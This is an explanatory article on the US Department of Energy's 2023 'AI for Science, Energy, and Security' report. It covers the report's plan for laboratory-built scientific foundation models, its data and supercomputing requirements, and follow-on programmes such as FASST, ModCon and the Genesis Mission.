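# The US Department of Energy's 2023 report "AI for Science, Energy, and Security" and its plan for scientific foundation models

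## What the report is and how it changed the laboratories' AI plans

*Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security* (2023), by Carter, Feddema and colleagues from six US national laboratories, proposes what the Department of Energy (DOE) should do with artificial intelligence over the next ten to twenty years. One proposal is that DOE build its own large AI models and train them on scientific papers, measurements, simulation output and computer code.

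Together, DOE's 17 national laboratories run supercomputers, particle accelerators, giant lasers and much of the country's nuclear weapons work. Two branches of the department guided the workshops that led to the 2023 report. The Office of Science funds basic research, and Argonne National Laboratory, one of the 17, describes it as the largest single supporter of basic physical-science research in the United States. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is responsible for nuclear weapons and nonproliferation. Both branches rely heavily on computer simulation of physics. The Office of Science uses it for problems such as climate and fusion, and the NNSA uses it partly as a substitute for nuclear tests.

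### Foundation models and surrogate models

Carter and colleagues take their definition of "foundation model", the central term in the plan, from a 2021 Stanford paper, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, by Rishi Bommasani and many co-authors. A foundation model is one "trained on broad data (generally using self-supervision at scale)" that people can adapt "to a wide range of downstream tasks". Self-supervised training needs no human labels. The developer hides part of the data, such as a word in a sentence, and trains the model to predict it. The method suits DOE because its laboratories hold vast amounts of data, and experts have labelled very little of it.

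A surrogate model is narrower than a foundation model. Researchers run a simulation that needs a lot of computing a limited number of times, then train a model to predict its results for new inputs. Carter and colleagues give an example from fusion research, where a surrogate called SGTC runs more than 5,000 times faster than GTC, the plasma simulation code it imitates. That speed could allow predictions while an experiment is running, but SGTC can't do anything except imitate GTC. The foundation model they propose for chemistry could, with a little extra data for each task, help find better catalysts, ways of separating rare earths, and electrolytes for energy storage. They cite a weather and climate model from Microsoft Research as an existing foundation model outside language.

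### From exascale computing to AI

DOE's scientists had planned on this scale before. In 2007 they held town halls on exascale computing, meaning machines that perform at least a billion billion (10^18) arithmetic operations a second. In *AI for Science Town Halls*, Nichols, Stevens and Yelick (2019) traced the Exascale Computing Project (ECP) back to those meetings, through more than ten later workshops. The ECP brought together over 1,000 scientists, engineers and support staff from the laboratories, universities and industry to prepare software and applications for the new machines. In 2022 DOE deployed the first of these, Frontier, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. It was the world's first exascale supercomputer.

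In *AI for Science*, a set of slides, Stevens, Taylor and colleagues called AI "What's Next After Exascale" and noted that they had modelled their new town halls on a series of meetings in 2007. The four town halls took place between July and October 2019 in Chicago, Oak Ridge, Berkeley and Washington. The Department of Energy counted more than 1,300 scientists at them, from all 17 of its laboratories, 39 companies and over 90 universities.

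The resulting report, *AI for Science*, by Stevens, Nichols and Yelick, appeared in February 2020, before the term "foundation model" existed. In it, sixteen expert teams each described the state of their area and set out a roadmap for the next decade. They used the term "AI" broadly. The definition in insideHPC's *Argonne Publishes AI for Science Report* (2020) includes machine learning, statistical methods, data analytics and automated control.

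Three workshops followed in 2022, at Tennessee State University in June, the University of California, Davis in July and Bowie State University in Maryland in August. The July workshop covered foundation models and the use of AI to design materials and structures. Its working groups discussed uses in areas including biomedicine, data in the physical sciences, emerging threats and policy analysis. The report has one lead author from each of six laboratories: Argonne, Lawrence Berkeley, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Sandia. The laboratories released it in June 2023, though its cover is dated May.

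Argonne, Oak Ridge and Berkeley, which belong to the Office of Science, hosted the 2019 town halls. For the 2023 report, they were joined by the NNSA's weapons laboratories, Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia. Their involvement added the word "Security" to the title and a long chapter on the NNSA's work, from weapons design to the detection of secret nuclear programmes.

### Written on both sides of ChatGPT

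The last workshop took place in August 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November. The chapter on foundation models still features GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as its main example, despite a few later additions such as the Microsoft climate model from January 2023. A box headed "Game-changing opportunity" contains a paragraph GPT-3 wrote when asked about the importance of AI to the United States and to DOE's mission. The paragraph mentions energy efficiency, better forecasts and protection of the grid, and reads like promotional copy.

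Carter and colleagues finished the executive summary and introduction in the spring of 2023, and the tone there is different. In a footnote, they note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in the months it took to compile the report, and they take this as proof of the "urgency and criticality" of the research. In the introduction, they cite GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, to show how much computing the proposed work would need.

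The timetable for foundation models also suits a long research programme more than the "urgent and immediate action" that the introduction calls for. The chapter on these models projects prototypes with a million to a few billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) within one to three years. It allows ten years for a first generation of "digital subject matter experts", models with an expert's command of one field. According to the same chapter, industry's models already had hundreds of billions of parameters, or even trillions.

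The technical content of the plan for scientific foundation models was mostly in place before the public had heard of ChatGPT, so the plan was not a reaction to it. ChatGPT added an argument for moving quickly, but that argument is weaker than it looks, because a chatbot's popularity with a hundred million users is little evidence that the same methods will work on plasma data or crystal structures. GPT-4 is better evidence, since it showed that performance was still improving with scale, but its strengths were also in language and code.

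### Campaigns in place of grassroots adoption

The largest change from 2020 is in organisation. Carter and colleagues write that the state of AI in 2019 suggested large gains would come from "grassroots adoption and exploration", with many groups each trying AI methods on their own problems. They do not want to stop this, but they argue that on its own it would produce only incremental advances while other countries invest in something bigger. They conclude that "global leadership cannot be achieved through incremental nor solely grassroots progress".

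What they ask for instead is a set of coordinated campaigns on the model of the ECP, each with hundreds of people from the laboratories, universities and industry. A campaign team would

- gather and prepare data from across DOE's laboratories;
- fill gaps in the experimental data with output from simulations;
- design, train and evaluate large models, usually surrogates or foundation models;
- build the shared software, networks and methods that the models need.

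The number of campaigns is unspecified. If each of the report's six AI areas had one campaign of 300 people, the total would be 1,800, well above the staff of the Exascale Computing Project (ECP).

Part of the case against relying on grassroots work is practical. A single research group cannot book an exascale computer for months, and it has no authority to collect data from a dozen other laboratories. If the most useful models need both that computing time and that data, somebody has to organise the effort from above.

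The report's own examples fit less well with the claim that small projects yield only small advances. In one highlighted success, a Livermore team working on laser fusion trained a neural network on 30,000 simulations that took little compute, then corrected it with data from just 19 real experiments. The corrected network predicted new experiments much better than the simulations alone. Cosmologists at DOE built surrogates that cut the time for certain calculations by a factor of more than a billion. Neither project needed a campaign of hundreds of people. The argument for campaigns therefore depends on the very large, shared models, because the record up to 2023 suggests that small projects were already working rather well for surrogates.

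### The five macrotrends

Carter and colleagues list five "macrotrends" in AI, many of them led by industry, to explain why the shared models matter. They admit that following a direction set by companies would be unfamiliar to DOE, which invented and led much of simulation technology for fifty years.

The first trend is that models are getting larger and showing abilities that smaller ones lack. Training them takes more computing than even the biggest simulations in the Exascale Computing Project (ECP). The second trend is that this training depends on extensive work to prepare and encode many kinds of data.

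The argument depends mostly on the third trend. In traditional scientific computing, a team builds one model for one task. A foundation model is a single model that many teams adapt to many tasks, a relation the report writes as "1:n". Carter and colleagues compare it to a large scientific instrument, such as a telescope, which a community shares because no single group could afford its own.

The report does not calculate when a shared model would be cheaper than separate ones, but the calculation is simple. Let *F* be the cost of training the shared model, *a* the cost of adapting it to one task, and *b* the cost of building a separate model for that task. For *n* tasks, the shared model is cheaper when *F* + *na* < *nb*, or *n* > *F* / (*b* − *a*). Even a very expensive model can save money if adapting it is cheap and there are enough tasks. If every new task needs a lot of fresh data and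 expert attention, *a* approaches *b* and the advantage disappears. The chapter on foundation models gives no values for these quantities, so a reader cannot tell how many tasks would be enough.

The report does give an example of one model doing many jobs. In 2020, scientists at Waseda University in Japan combined 14 sources of data from 10 materials-science projects and trained a single neural network to predict more than 40 quantities. This supports the idea that pooling data across projects can work in science, but it gives less support to the case for campaigns, because the paper describing the work has two authors.

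Sharing also carries a risk that the formula leaves out. Carter and colleagues reprint a warning from Bommasani and colleagues that heavy reliance on a few models makes them "singular points of failure", because a flaw in a shared model passes into everything that people build on it. The third trend therefore depends on the fourth, which is the need for much more extensive testing than simulations get today. The fifth trend is that the software effort is also large, but a model that serves a whole community can justify it, whereas today many separate teams each write their own models and tests.

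### A proposal without a price

Foundation models are one of six "AI approaches" in the report and take up one of its 19 chapters. The other five approaches are surrogate models, predicting properties and designing materials or systems to specification, controlling complex engineered systems such as reactors and power grids, robotic laboratories that choose their own experiments, and AI for programming. Later chapters cover how all six apply to DOE's missions, and then the software, mathematics, data, hardware and staff they would require. Several of the report's most concrete promises, including the thousandfold faster climate model, depend on surrogate models and could be met even if scientific foundation models failed.

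The report proposed a programme but did not establish one. The Office of Science and the NNSA gave guidance, but the authors worked for the laboratories, which had no power to fund the recommendations and stood to receive much of the money if DOE agreed to them. That is normal for a workshop report, and such reports can lead to real projects, as the exascale town halls did. It does mean that the report is an argument for a programme rather than an independent assessment of one.

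The report also gives no budget. The foundation model chapter calls for "national-scale investment" without naming a sum. The chapters on the Office of Science, energy technology, DOE's clean-energy targets and the NNSA each have a section on the investment needed, which lists datasets, software, partnerships and facilities but no total cost. These chapters do include dollar figures, but none is the cost of a campaign. They include the F-35 fighter's budget overrun of roughly $200 billion, the cost of the 2003 blackout, about $10 billion, and the annual revenue of the chip-design software industry, some $30 billion.

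## The case for models built by the national laboratories

The argument that Carter and colleagues make for DOE's own foundation models has four steps:

1. Foundation models suit DOE's sciences, which have a great deal of data and few expert labels.
2. Companies will not build the models that these sciences need.
3. Only DOE has the data, computers, teams and mission to build them.
4. DOE should therefore build them, as instruments that many research groups share.

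It is possible to accept the first three steps and still reject the last.

### What they want DOE to build

The plan centres on models called digital subject matter experts. Each would roughly match an experienced scientist's expertise in one field, such as materials science or the physics of very hot, dense matter. It would train on everything DOE holds in that field, including simulation output, measurements, old datasets and simulation source code, and even on the field's whole published literature. Carter and colleagues expect such a model to predict how a physical system will evolve, find published results that contradict each other, and design a device or compound to a specification. They also hope it would pass knowledge on to junior staff.

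The first of the chapter's two "grand challenges" is to build a set of these models. The second is to connect several of them to conventional simulations, an approach called cognitive simulation. A simulation works out consequences from equations, while a trained model generalises from data. A fusion code might use a trained model for its slowest calculation at every step, while another model proposed the next design to simulate. The trained model has to respond very quickly, because the simulation can't continue without each result. Neural networks also usually calculate with fewer digits than simulations do. Carter and colleagues admit that the link between the two still "requires a significant demonstration".

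### Learning from data without labels

Self-supervised training works well on text because predicting a missing word well requires a model to learn grammar, the subject under discussion and quite a few facts. Predicting a hidden part of a crystal or a plasma may teach a model much less. Carter and colleagues accept this, and say that researchers will have to invent a meaningful training task for each new type of scientific data.

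The report's example of molecular design shows how hard it could be to find a training task that needs no labels. The report calls for a model that can generate polymers, crystals, proteins or drug compounds with the properties a user asks for. The obvious equivalent of predicting a missing word is predicting a missing atom, but the rules of chemical bonding often determine the answer. A model could score well on that task and learn nothing about how a protein folds or whether a crystal conducts electricity. It would learn more from predicting a molecule's energy. However, somebody would first have to calculate the energies with quantum simulations that need a lot of computing time, and those energies are labels, which the method was meant to avoid.

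How best to represent a molecule is also an open question. A string of letters leaves out most of its three-dimensional shape. A graph of atoms and bonds records the connections but not how a long chain folds. Atomic coordinates capture the shape, but they change whenever the molecule rotates, so the model has to treat rotated copies as the same molecule. Carter and colleagues say that the best representation and the right training tasks are both unknown, and call for a "technical moonshot" to show that the approach works across several fields.

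The Livermore fusion study, offered as early evidence for these models, tested something easier than learning from unlabelled data, because every simulation it used was labelled with its result. The target design had nine variables. Testing every combination of two settings per variable would have taken 2⁹ = 512 experiments, and the team had 19. The 30,000 simulations were enough to cover about three settings per variable (3⁹ = 19,683). The study used transfer learning, in which a network applies what it learned from one dataset to another, and this is a good way to get more from scarce experiments.

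The Waseda team tested whether one model could learn from very different kinds of materials data: measured properties, chemical structures, process steps and plain text. Most earlier networks could predict only a few properties from such data. The team turned the records into graphs so that a single network could use all of them. This network also learned from labelled data, with the properties it was trained to predict serving as the labels.

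Neither network was a large foundation model. Carter and colleagues concede that nobody had yet demonstrated one for science or national security using data other than text and natural images. They do cite models of protein and DNA sequences, but these sequences are strings of letters, which makes them unusually easy to treat as text.

### What companies have built

Some of the best evidence since then comes from weather forecasting, but companies did much of that work, which complicates the rest of the argument. Carter and colleagues had predicted that the "commercial community" would not adequately develop training tasks for fields such as materials design and fluid simulation. They thought DOE's mix of specialists should develop them, since AI research had concentrated on language and pictures.

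The National Academies' *Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery and Innovation* (2025), by a committee of 11 experts, reviews what has happened since the 2023 plan. One example is Aurora, a Microsoft model that shares its name with Argonne's supercomputer. It has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on more than a million hours of geophysical data. It forecasts weather, air quality, ocean waves and the tracks of tropical cyclones better than conventional methods do, and with less computing. Having one model do several jobs was an aim of the 2023 plan. The committee also lists ORBIT, an Oak Ridge model with 113 billion parameters, but describes its "potential" to speed up climate projections rather than results like Aurora's.

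Companies have moved into biology and materials as well. *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, a 2026 analysis from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, concludes that industry has led the development of scientific AI models. One example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure, which was trained on the Protein Data Bank. That database grew out of a collection started by DOE's Brookhaven laboratory. The 2023 argument makes little allowance for this division of labour, in which a national laboratory helps to create the data and a company builds the model.

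General-purpose models have also become useful to laboratory scientists, often for running other software. DOE set up the ModCon consortium to help its laboratories build AI models. According to slides from ModCon (2026), the consortium's toolkit for preparing scientific data works with commercial agents such as Claude and Codex. Its software for coordinating agents ran Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, on 2,048 nodes of Argonne's Aurora machine. The National Academies committee reports that researchers at Livermore have used AI agents on two supercomputers to automate fusion simulations. This achieves part of the second grand challenge's goal without a digital subject matter expert in fusion.

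Laboratory-built models have the clearest advantage in narrower work. Building a surrogate for a laboratory's own plasma code requires the code, a lot of its output, and people who can tell when the result is nonsense. Weapons scientists can also tune models on classified data that a company can't freely use. IFP judges that off-the-shelf language models will not be enough for DOE's current research goals, and that many of those goals will require custom models.

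In fusion, though, neither companies nor the laboratories have yet produced a true foundation model. Several groups have trained networks to replace plasma simulations by predicting each moment from the last. Each prediction becomes the input for the next, so small errors build up. The usual network designs also don't guarantee that predictions obey conservation laws, and a common type can't easily handle the complicated shapes of magnetic fusion devices. The committee concluded that these surrogates can't yet form the basis of a true foundation model for fusion.

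Direct comparisons would help settle which models are better at which scientific tasks, but in April 2026 ModCon was still developing a leaderboard for them. For now, the claim that industry would neglect scientific models looks wrong in general. It is more plausible that companies will neglect some fields where the data are secret, the customers are few or the physics is especially difficult.

### What DOE has that others lack

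Carter and colleagues write that no other body is "fully positioned" to build these models in fields such as fusion, nuclear weapons and climate. They point to DOE's mixed teams of computer scientists and physical scientists, its data and its supercomputers, and argue that the combination is unique.

But DOE can't outspend the companies. The National Academies committee said the leading companies' efforts each had between $10 billion and more than $75 billion in backing, which DOE would be "hard pressed to match". It suggested that DOE avoid competing directly on general-purpose models. The committee did agree that DOE has lasting advantages, including its workforce, its experimental facilities, its scientific data and its ability to take on long, risky problems.

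DOE's position is more unusual in some fields than in others. No company has an archive of nuclear tests. But one of the three models that Carter and colleagues describe in detail is for cancer treatment, and it would need health data from around the world, most of which DOE does not hold. DOE also has more competition in robotic laboratories than it once did. The national laboratories pioneered them for materials research, but IFP notes that start-ups such as Lila Sciences and Periodic Labs have since raised significant capital to develop the field.

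DOE owns the resources to build these models, but its data are not all ready to use. Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science, said in November 2026 that "a huge amount of effort" was still necessary to prepare existing datasets for AI (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). If the data are DOE's special advantage, the department has not yet made much use of them.

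### Building models or adapting them

Even if DOE has a unique combination of assets, it could publish better data, adapt companies' models and test the results without training large models of its own. The foundation model chapter does not compare the costs of these options.

The National Academies committee considered what DOE should leave to industry. It recommended using companies' advances, and cited a collaboration between Los Alamos and OpenAI. It also concluded that DOE has reason to develop foundation models internally, because private interests will not meet all of the government's needs in security and science. This argument is more modest than the 2023 report's, because it holds even if companies build many good scientific models, as long as they leave some public needs unmet.

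The National Academies disclose that DOE paid for the study and helped to write its questions, so it is not a fully independent endorsement. But the committee also warned about the opportunity cost of favouring AI over more mature methods, and it found that experts do not yet consider foundation models reliable enough for high-stakes security decisions.

Under IFP's stricter test, DOE should ask what any new model would add to those industry already offers. A good answer might be that anyone could download the model, that building it would train scientists in modern methods, or that it would draw on knowledge found only in the laboratories.

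Carter and colleagues want whole communities to share a few large models as instruments, but they also want training to become routine enough for many teams to do it, without a "heroic" effort for each model. These goals are in some tension, because if training becomes that easy, more groups will train their own models and fewer will need the shared ones. By April 2026 ModCon had catalogued more than 330 models and agents from DOE and the wider research community, which looks more like a large collection of tools than a few shared instruments.

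### How the forecasts have held up

Carter and colleagues gave time frames for some of their predictions. Counted from the report's release in June 2023, the first ended in mid-2026 and the second runs to mid-2028.

| Forecast | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| **1–3 years:** prototype models with millions to billions of parameters in a few fields | Met, and far exceeded in size by ORBIT in 2024 |
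| **1–3 years:** good self-supervised methods for several types of data in one or two fields | Met in weather and climate, with much of the work by companies |
| **1–3 years:** curated datasets that combine several types of data | Partly met. ModCon has catalogues covering petabytes of data and a first standard for describing datasets, but much of the data still needs preparation |
| **3–5 years:** proof-of-principle applications and theory for robust training | Too early to score. Weather models are a good start, while fusion still lacks stable long-range predictions |
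| **3–5 years:** larger models that teams can train regularly | Too early to score. In April 2026 ModCon was still preparing guidance on how to balance model size, data and computing |

The forecasts underestimated model size and were too optimistic about data. Weather is also an unusually favorable test case, because forecasters already had decades of global records in consistent formats, and few of DOE's other fields start with comparable data.

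### From FASST to the Genesis Mission

The government took up the idea fairly quickly. In his 2024 slides, *Frontier AI for Science, Security and Technology*, Rick Stevens of Argonne, one of the 2023 report's lead authors, connects the report to President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The order directed DOE to work with partners on foundation models for science, energy and security.

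DOE then proposed a programme called Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST). At its launch in May 2024, deputy energy secretary David Turk asked people to imagine something like ChatGPT that "speaks physics and chemistry", according to Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative* (2024). In the July roadmap, DOE promised "the world's most powerful integrated scientific AI systems", according to insideHPC's *DOE Announces AI for Science Roadmap* (2024).

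A Senate bill would have given DOE $2.4 billion a year for five years to pay for this work. A committee approved an amended version in November 2024, but AGORA (2024), a database of AI legislation, lists the bill as defunct. FASST itself never got beyond planning, according to IFP.

The Trump administration revived the idea in November 2025 as the Genesis Mission, a DOE-led effort to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. The executive order calls for a platform to "train scientific foundation models" on federal data but provides no funding. The first $320 million in awards followed in December, including $30 million for the Transformational AI Models Consortium (ModCon) and $40 million for a shared cloud service. Zhang (2025), in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*, observed that some of the competitions had opened in 2024, so part of this was earlier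 work under a new name.

Stevens is ModCon's director, and the consortium carries over a good deal of the 2023 plan. Argonne National Laboratory's *ModCon* describes 13 initial teams. Those working on fusion, combustion, biology and the power grid all propose foundation models, though this work is still to come. The other teams have aims such as better particle accelerators or faster chip design. When ModCon asked its teams what AI research they needed most, seven asked for surrogates, more than for anything else. Only some of the teams had replied, but the result suggests that narrower models remain at least as important to them as digital experts.

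The wider mission is also less centralised than the campaigns Carter and colleagues wanted. DOE had chosen 297 projects by October 2026, when it announced 12 larger awards worth $159 million in total, or about $13 million each. One, led by the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems, will build a detailed virtual copy of a fusion device. Another, led by the University of California San Diego, will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). These are sensible projects, but hundreds of separate awards look a lot like the "grassroots" research that Carter and colleagues considered insufficient in the 2023 report.

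The sums announced for Genesis are large, but much of the support is not new money for DOE's models. In July 2026 the White House announced more than $5 billion in commitments from over 15 federal agencies, including research awards, datasets and facilities (*Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). Companies have pledged another $2.5 billion, in forms such as computing time and access to their models. These pledges make DOE more dependent on the industry, whose neglect of science was the reason given for the programme.

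Wilkinson reported in late November that both chambers of Congress had rejected a $1.2 billion request for a new DOE office for AI and quantum computing. A draft Senate bill would allow up to about $468 million for Genesis work, roughly a fifth of the yearly sum in the failed 2024 bill. Congress had not yet passed a final budget at the time. Gil said the mission was "limited by funding".

The money may also come at the expense of other research. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reported that overall federal funding for science is set to fall in 2027. Gil has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

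## The data and computing such models would need

DOE's best argument for building its own models is its data. Carter and colleagues say the department has to manage exabytes of it (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). The data comes from decades of simulations, experiments and field measurements at supercomputers, X-ray sources, particle colliders and environmental observatories. Some of DOE's computing centres have hundreds of petabytes of storage (a petabyte is a thousandth of an exabyte).

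### Why most of the data are not ready

Very little of this data can be used for training without preparation. Each facility has developed its own way of collecting, describing and archiving data, so two laboratories that test the same alloy may record the results in different formats and under different names. Many repositories leave out basic facts such as who produced a dataset and what kind of data it contains. Users often can't tell whether a dataset came from an experiment or a simulation, and a model trained on such data may learn a simulation's errors as if they were facts about nature.

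Some of the data no longer exist because many facilities lack long-term storage and have to delete old results to make room for new ones. New instruments will make the storage shortage worse. An upgrade to the X-ray laser at SLAC, a DOE laboratory in California, raises its rate from 120 pulses a second to a million. Argonne's upgraded X-ray source could produce data up to 1,000 times faster than before.

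Other data exist but are off limits. Weapons records are classified, and companies such as power grid operators don't want to reveal how their systems run. These restrictions often prevent researchers from combining datasets even within DOE.

The FAIR principles for sharing scientific data (findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable) are widely accepted, but DOE's facilities have been slow to adopt them because changing their existing systems is expensive. Adopting them would also solve only part of the problem, since people usually apply them with human readers in mind. A scientist who downloads a file can read the accompanying paper to work out what the third column means, but model-training software needs that information in a form it can process, for millions of files. Carter and colleagues describe preparing data in this way as the most resource-intensive part of AI research.

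### Active collective memory

"AI for Science, Energy, and Security" proposes a connected store of all the data and models that DOE produces, called "active collective memory". The name comes from a comparison with human memory, which can recall the same event in outline or in detail and changes with experience. The data would stay at many sites, but software would index all of it and control who could see what.

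The store would hold trained models as well as data. Carter and colleagues give the example of a 3D-printing system that has to make a new part. It would search for dozens of similar print jobs across the laboratories, find the models that other teams had trained on them, adapt the best ones and use them to plan the job. To make this search possible without labels typed in by hand, an AI system would convert each dataset into a list of numbers that captures its main features, so that similar datasets have similar lists.

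AI "librarians" would write missing descriptions of data, check its quality, and arrange new simulations or experiments to fill gaps. A researcher could find out whether somebody had already done an experiment before repeating it.

The plan is somewhat circular, because DOE needs AI to organise its data but the AI needs organised data to learn from. Carter and colleagues get around this by starting with astronomy and high-energy physics, which already have standard databases. They allow one to three years for rules on formats, privacy and security, three to five years for common exchange formats, and up to ten years for the complete system, including classified data. This order is sensible, but it leaves the fields with the messiest records until late, even though a shared model would help them most.

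Moving all the data to one place isn't a realistic alternative. DOE's research network connects its laboratories at 400 gigabits a second or more. At 400 gigabits a second, a petabyte takes under six hours to transfer, but an exabyte takes about 230 days.

### Federated learning

For data that can't be moved, Carter and colleagues propose federated learning, which trains one model on data kept at several sites. For example, if Argonne, Oak Ridge and Berkeley had 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 confidential battery tests, they could train one model on all 10,000 without any test data leaving the lab that holds it.

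1. A central supercomputer sends all three laboratories the same model. One of its parameters has the value 1.00.
2. Each laboratory trains its copy on its own tests. Argonne's data raise the parameter by 0.10, Oak Ridge's lower it by 0.20 and Berkeley's raise it by 0.40.
3. The laboratories send back these changes but keep the test records.
4. The central machine averages the changes, giving more weight to laboratories with more tests: 0.6 × 0.10 − 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.04. The new value is 1.04.
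5. The central machine sends out the updated model, and the cycle repeats until the model stops improving.

The same thing happens to every parameter at once.

The changes can reveal something about the data. Carter and colleagues cite a 2017 method, secure aggregation, that helps prevent this. Each pair of laboratories agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its changes and the other subtracts. The random numbers cancel in the total, so the central machine can compute the sum but not any single laboratory's changes. With only three members, though, two could pool what they know and work out the third's changes. The finished model may also have memorised some records, so a model trained on weapons data would probably have to stay classified.

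Another difficulty is that the laboratories' data differ. In the example, they would move the parameter in different directions, and the average may not suit any of the laboratories. Carter and colleagues list learning from such mismatched data as a research problem. Federated learning also does not fix poor records, because all three laboratories have to describe their batteries in the same way before they start.

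Model size is a further obstacle. One update to a trillion-parameter model takes up about two terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, and sending it at 400 gigabits a second would take 40 seconds in each direction. The transfers alone would take two and a half years over a million rounds. Laboratories can train for longer between exchanges, but then their copies of the model drift further apart. Each site would also need a machine big enough to hold the model. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) gives the minimum memory for standard training as 16 bytes per parameter. A trillion parameters would therefore need 16 terabytes, the combined memory of 125 of the graphics processors (GPUs) in Argonne's Aurora supercomputer.

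Federated learning therefore looks more useful for smaller models in one field, such as one that predicts power cuts from several grid operators' records, than for the largest foundation models.

### The comparison with OpenAI's computer

DOE's position in computing looked stronger. Carter and colleagues wrote that by late 2023 Frontier and Aurora alone would have "nearly five times the computational capacity" of the OpenAI system that trained GPT-4. They gave no figure for OpenAI's machine and did not say which numerical precision they used for the comparison.

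A computer's speed depends heavily on the precision of the numbers it processes. Simulations usually store each number in 64 bits, because small rounding errors can build up and ruin the result. AI training can use less precise numbers, mostly 16-bit, which modern processors handle much faster. *AERIS* (Hatanpää, Ku and colleagues, 2025) reports that each of Aurora's GPUs can do up to 45 trillion operations a second at 32 bits and 458 trillion at 16 bits. Across all 63,744 GPUs, that is about 2.9 exaflops at 32 bits and 29 exaflops at 16 bits (one exaflop is 10^18 operations a second). A comparison that used one precision for DOE and another for OpenAI could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

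The expected date for Aurora was also wrong. Aurora ranked second among the world's supercomputers in June 2024 (*Scaling MPI Applications on Aurora*, 2025), but Argonne was still preparing it for acceptance tests that October (Martin, *ALCF Resources and Argonne Initiatives in AI for Science*, 2024) and opened it to researchers in January 2025 (insideHPC, *Argonne Releases Aurora Exascale Supercomputer to Researchers*, 2025). Carter and colleagues had expected Aurora to have twice Frontier's capacity, and so to supply two-thirds of the combined total. Without Aurora, by their own estimates, DOE had less than twice OpenAI's capacity in late 2023.

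DOE also can't give all of that capacity to one model. Martin lists three programmes that divide the time on Argonne's machines. The largest, INCITE, awards 60 percent through a yearly competition open to every field of science. A programme for DOE's own priorities gets 20 percent, and the laboratory's director allocates the rest. A company can reserve a whole cluster for months for one training run, but at Argonne the same run would displace work in fields from cosmology to drug design.

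### Hybrid or dedicated machines

Carter and colleagues are more cautious in the chapter on computing than in the introduction. They admit that DOE's supercomputers are "materially different" from the systems industry uses for its largest models, and that DOE designed few of them with AI in mind. Training, for example, needs fast access to small pieces of data scattered through a huge collection, and DOE did not build its storage for that.

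"AI for Science, Energy, and Security" sets out two options for DOE, which could buy hybrid machines that handle both simulation and AI, or separate machines for AI alone. The report leans towards hybrids, which would suit cognitive simulation but will be slower at training than dedicated machines of the same cost. With either option, linking DOE's experimental facilities and training the models would take "at least several additional exascale machines".

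### How long a trillion-parameter model would take

A rough calculation shows what the largest models would demand of Aurora. For each token (a small piece of text or other data), a model does about two operations per parameter to make its prediction. It does about four more to work out how each parameter should change. Training therefore takes about 6 × parameters × tokens operations. For a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, that is

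6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

In *AuroraGPT*, a set of slides from Argonne, Foster gives a measured 16-bit speed of about 180 trillion operations a second for each half-GPU, or "tile". Aurora has 127,488 tiles, which makes 22.9 × 10^18 operations a second, though the slide misprints the unit as teraflops. Foster assumes that real training would reach 40 percent of that speed, so the run would take about 1.3 × 10^7 seconds, or 150 days on the entire machine.

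The efficiency assumption is reasonable. Foreman (2025) reports in *AuroraGPT* that the weather model AERIS sustained about 10 exaflops on 120,960 tiles, roughly 46 percent of the benchmark speed for that many tiles. However, engineers had designed a new way of dividing the work specifically for that model.

Other assumptions matter more:

- **Share of the machine.** With a tenth of Aurora, the run would take about four years. Even the whole INCITE share would mean about 250 days.
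- **Tokens.** The estimate uses 20 tokens per parameter, a rule of thumb from language models. Nobody has established the right ratio for plasma or crystal data. Developers now often use far more tokens for small models, and ten times as many would mean ten times the wait.
- **Design.** In a "mixture of experts", the model uses only some of its parameters for each token. The largest model that Vooturi and colleagues tested has 220 billion parameters but uses 10 billion at a time. At that ratio, the trillion-parameter run would need about a week of Aurora. The real saving would be smaller, because the processors have to pass more data around and some have more work than others.

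So DOE had enough computing power in principle, if it chose an efficient design and could reserve much of a machine. Keeping the run going would still be difficult. Foreman lists problems with Aurora's network, new software and shared file system, which other users' jobs can disrupt. For an August 2026 lecture at Argonne, *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, Foreman (2026) planned about 30 minutes on starting a run and 60 on keeping it running, with topics such as hardware failures and automatic restarts.

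### AuroraGPT

Argonne has tried to build a general scientific model of this kind, called AuroraGPT. Foster describes it as a series of language models with 7 billion, 70 billion, 200 billion and eventually a trillion parameters. The first would learn from text, and advanced models that handle many types of scientific data would follow in 2025 and 2026. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's project page, *AuroraGPT*, gives a range of 8 billion to "400 billion or more" parameters.

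Argonne has described training much smaller models. By December 2025, according to Foreman, it had trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens and a 2-billion-parameter model on 7 trillion. Intel, which makes Aurora's processors, used the machine to train a separate family of models called Mula. The table compares these runs with the trillion-parameter estimate, using the same formula and counting only the parameters used for each token.

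| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Share of Aurora's nodes | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trillion-parameter estimate | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 100% | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| AuroraGPT-7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 0.6% | 8.4 × 10^22 |
| AuroraGPT-2B | 2 billion | 7 trillion | 2.4% and 4.9% (two runs) | 8.4 × 10^22 each |
| Mula-7B | 6.9 billion (1.3 billion in use) | 4 trillion | 2.4% | 3.1 × 10^22 |
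| Mula-220B | 220 billion (10 billion in use) | 100 billion | 2.4% | 6 × 10^21 |

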